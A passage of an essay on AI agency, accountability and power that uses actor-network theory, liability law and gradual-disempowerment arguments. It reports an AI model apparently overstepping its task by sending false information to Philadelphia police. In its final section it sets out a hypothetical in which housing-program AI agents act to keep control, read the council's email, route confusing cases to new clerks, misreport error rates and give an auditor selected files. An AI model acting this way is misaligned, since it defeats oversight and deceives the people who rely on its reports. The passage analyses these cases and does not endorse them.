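Timaite and Castelle fear that talk of AI agency will have a similar effect. A company that persuades the public that its models are agents may be able to shift blame from itself and its developers onto opaque software. If the law recognized AI agents as persons, companies could then avoid liability for what their products did, which Timaite and Castelle call "agency washing". They also cite the sociologist Monica Casper, who warned in 1994 that attributing agency to nonhumans, as ANT researchers often do, might deflect attention from human power and accountability.

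Their own view comes from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency along two dimensions.

- *Flexibility* is the capacity to control one's behavior, to design it so that it accomplishes something, and to anticipate how others will react.
- *Accountability* concerns how others treat the behavior. They may praise or blame someone for it, recognize a right to do it, or hold that person to a duty.

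Timaite and Castelle think that talk of agency is meaningless without accountability. They suggest that people who use AI agents ask themselves whether they would blame the agent for a failure, accept its explanation as an answer for what it did, or give it a present and expect one in return. They think that if these questions sound absurd, the software is not yet an agent in the full sense.

By this standard, Claude Haiku 4.5 was not an agent in Philadelphia. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the police said that "technology companies" must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement, and they demanded nothing from the model. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials also met with representatives of Anthropic.

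This isn't a clear case of agency washing either. Anthropic's report makes Claude the subject of its sentences and refers to "model actions" in its title, but it also mentions the gap in the instructions, and the company said what it would change. The general worry about agency washing remains, because the tip did little harm and Anthropic risked fairly little by admitting to it. A company facing a billion-dollar lawsuit would have a much stronger motive to blame its model.

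Letting accountability settle who is an agent creates a problem. If a company persuaded courts and the public to blame its model, the model would on this view become an agent, and critics could not object that the company had described it wrongly. They could still argue that the company ought to answer for the harm, but they would have to cite what its staff knew, what the staff could have prevented and what the model was able to do. Those facts were all true before anyone assigned blame.

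Enfield and Kockelman treat flexibility and accountability as separate dimensions of agency, so something can score high on one and low on the other. The model showed some flexibility when it wrote the tip, because it fitted its message to the page and its readers, but nobody held it accountable. Saying that a model pursues goals is a claim about its flexibility and does not excuse its maker. If anything, it makes the maker's position worse, because a company that knows its models tend to work around restrictions has less reason to be surprised when one does.

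### Liability without a theory of agency

Courts have long held people liable for harm without asking whether the thing that caused it was an agent. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case that ended in 1868, a mill owner had to compensate his neighbor after water from a new reservoir flooded the neighbor's mine, even though the mill owner had not been careless. The judges held that someone who brings a dangerous thing onto his land keeps it there at his own risk. They mentioned straying cattle as well as water, so the rule applied whether or not the thing that escaped was pursuing a goal, as cattle do when they look for grass.

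Lawmakers could take a similar approach to AI by making developers pay when their models harm other people in ways the developers did not intend. A court would then have to decide what the developer intended, but not whether the model intended anything.

Timaite and Castelle point to other legal tools that work in this way. Some legal scholars think courts could use existing rules that make one party pay for what another does, as employers do for their employees. These rules would suit AI agents, which have no money of their own. Governments can also license a limited range of actions. California has granted and revoked permission for driverless cars without first settling whether a car can act.

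However, liability would have given Anthropic little extra reason to prevent the false tip, which took up some police time but caused no measurable loss. A license could have required the company to keep its tests off live websites or to report incidents within days. But with either liability or licensing, engineers trying to prevent the next incident would still need to know whether a model that can't use a form will look for an email address.

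### Power as something to explain

Power affects what people will be able to do about the next case, whereas blame concerns what has already happened. Latour had unusual views about power.

Latour argued that power is a result of people carrying out orders and doesn't explain why they do, whereas most people think of it as something that a president or a company has and can use. An order has no force of its own, he argued, and spreads only if the people who receive it pass it on. Each of them may ignore it, change it or use it for something else. When many people do carry it out, we call whoever gave it powerful. Latour made the same point about society in a 1986 essay, which *What has become of critique* quotes, where he wrote that social scientists who appeal to society "have mistaken the effect for the cause".

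Mladenović and Prodanović (2026), in *The Actor-Network Theory and the Question of Power*, recount Callon's study of an electric car that the French electricity company EDF proposed in 1973. EDF's plan covered both the car's technical features and the kind of society that would drive it. Ministries, scientists and local transport authorities had roles in the plan, and Renault was to build the bodies. But Renault withdrew and promoted its own vision of the car's future. EDF had looked powerful as long as the others went along with it, and its project shrank to a limited run of commercial vehicles with lead-acid batteries.

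Latour accepted that some places have far more influence than others, and he attributed this to their "far safer connections with many more places". On this view, researchers can investigate power by tracing one connection at a time.

One such link stands out in Philadelphia, where the police learned from Anthropic about an entry in their own records. Nearly everything the public knows about what the model did that night also comes from the company's logs, which outsiders can't read. In Callon's terms, Anthropic became the model's spokesman, much as three biologists once spoke for the scallops. This gives a company under criticism an advantage that an analyst might miss by starting from the claim that AI companies are powerful. A government could give the public another source by placing its own evaluators inside AI companies.

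### Whether this hides domination

Several critics think that Latour's approach makes power look too easy to undo. *What has become of critique* argues that ANT exaggerates how fluid social arrangements are, and that its vocabulary is a poor fit for a time of lasting and growing inequality. Mladenović and Prodanović are more sympathetic, but they find it hard to see why some relations last so much longer than others if all of them are always open to renegotiation. Their main example is modern finance, where banks, digital technology and multinational companies depend on one another so closely that the system is very hard to change. They write that ANT can help researchers map these ties but doesn't explain how to break them.

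Susanne Lettow and Paul Rekret have also argued that approaches of this kind hide domination, while Mads Ejsing has defended the approaches. Defenders have a good case against the word "hide". Power can be the result of other things and still be entirely real, just as a debt results from signatures, laws and bank records but can still ruin someone. Latour wanted to explain inequality, and someone who knows which connections sustain it has a better idea of where to start changing it. Mladenović and Prodanović similarly see emancipation as a continuing effort to rearrange the relations that oppress people.

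The critics are more convincing when they say that results also become causes. A company with the most computing power can train the best models, attract the most customers and buy still more computing power. An analyst needs to trace how the company got its first advantage, but also to treat that advantage as part of the explanation for the next one. This is compatible with ANT, though Latour discourages it by warning against using power as an explanation.

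Domination involves more than strong connections. A hospital may depend completely on the local power company without being dominated by it. Calling a relation domination requires saying whose interests it serves, who can refuse and whether it is fair. Latour did not design his method to answer these questions, so Mladenović and Prodanović want to combine it with theories designed to answer them.

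### Losing control by drift and losing it to an opponent

The same strengths and gaps appear in arguments about whether people could lose control of their future to AI. The best-known arguments, including Carlsmith's, involve AI systems that seek power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any system trying to take over.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does more of this work, and does it better and more cheaply, these institutions will have less reason to care what people want. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and often listen to them less. Changes in the economy and the state could also reinforce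 one another. For example, companies that earn most of their money through AI could use that money to influence the laws that govern AI.

Competition is a large part of why people might let this happen even if their AI systems did what they were told. A firm that refuses on principle to replace its staff with AI may lose customers to one that does, and a country that slows down may fear falling behind its rivals. Each step can make sense to whoever takes it, even if almost nobody would choose the outcome.

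This argument is close to Latour's view of power, although it doesn't depend on him. If people have influence because others rely on them in many ways, they can lose it even when every law and constitution stays the same. There may be no one who took it from them, although someone who thinks of power as a possession would assume there was.

Suppose a city lets AI agents decide applications for housing assistance. At first clerks check every decision. They find few mistakes, so the city doesn't replace those who retire, and after ten years nobody on the staff knows the rules well enough to overrule the software. The council then decides to take the work back. Hiring and training people will be expensive, and the company that supplies the software may lobby against the plan, but the software itself does nothing to stop the council.

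Now suppose the agents have come to treat staying in charge of the program as a goal. They read about the plan in the council's email. They start sending the new clerks the most confusing cases, and then report that human decisions contain more errors. When the council hires an outside auditor, they give her a selection of files that makes the agents look good.

ANT suits the first case well. A researcher would trace how each retirement and software update removed a connection between the clerks and the decisions. Bennett's word "trajectory" also fits, because the city moved in a direction nobody had chosen. Hayles would add that the work of interpreting the files had passed from people to machines, so the clerks lost the ability to judge them.

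In the second case, these theories could describe each move after it happened. Researchers using ANT could treat the council's plan as a program and the agents' responses as an antiprogram. Hayles's criteria of flexibility and anticipation would apply to agents that prepare for an audit. But the confusing cases, the error reports and the selected files have little in common except their purpose. Only an account that includes the agents' goal would lead the council to expect another move after the audit.

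The two cases can also combine. After ten years of drift, very few people would be able to catch agents that wanted to stay in charge. Training new clerks would therefore help in both cases, but in the second the council should not discuss the plan in emails the agents can read.
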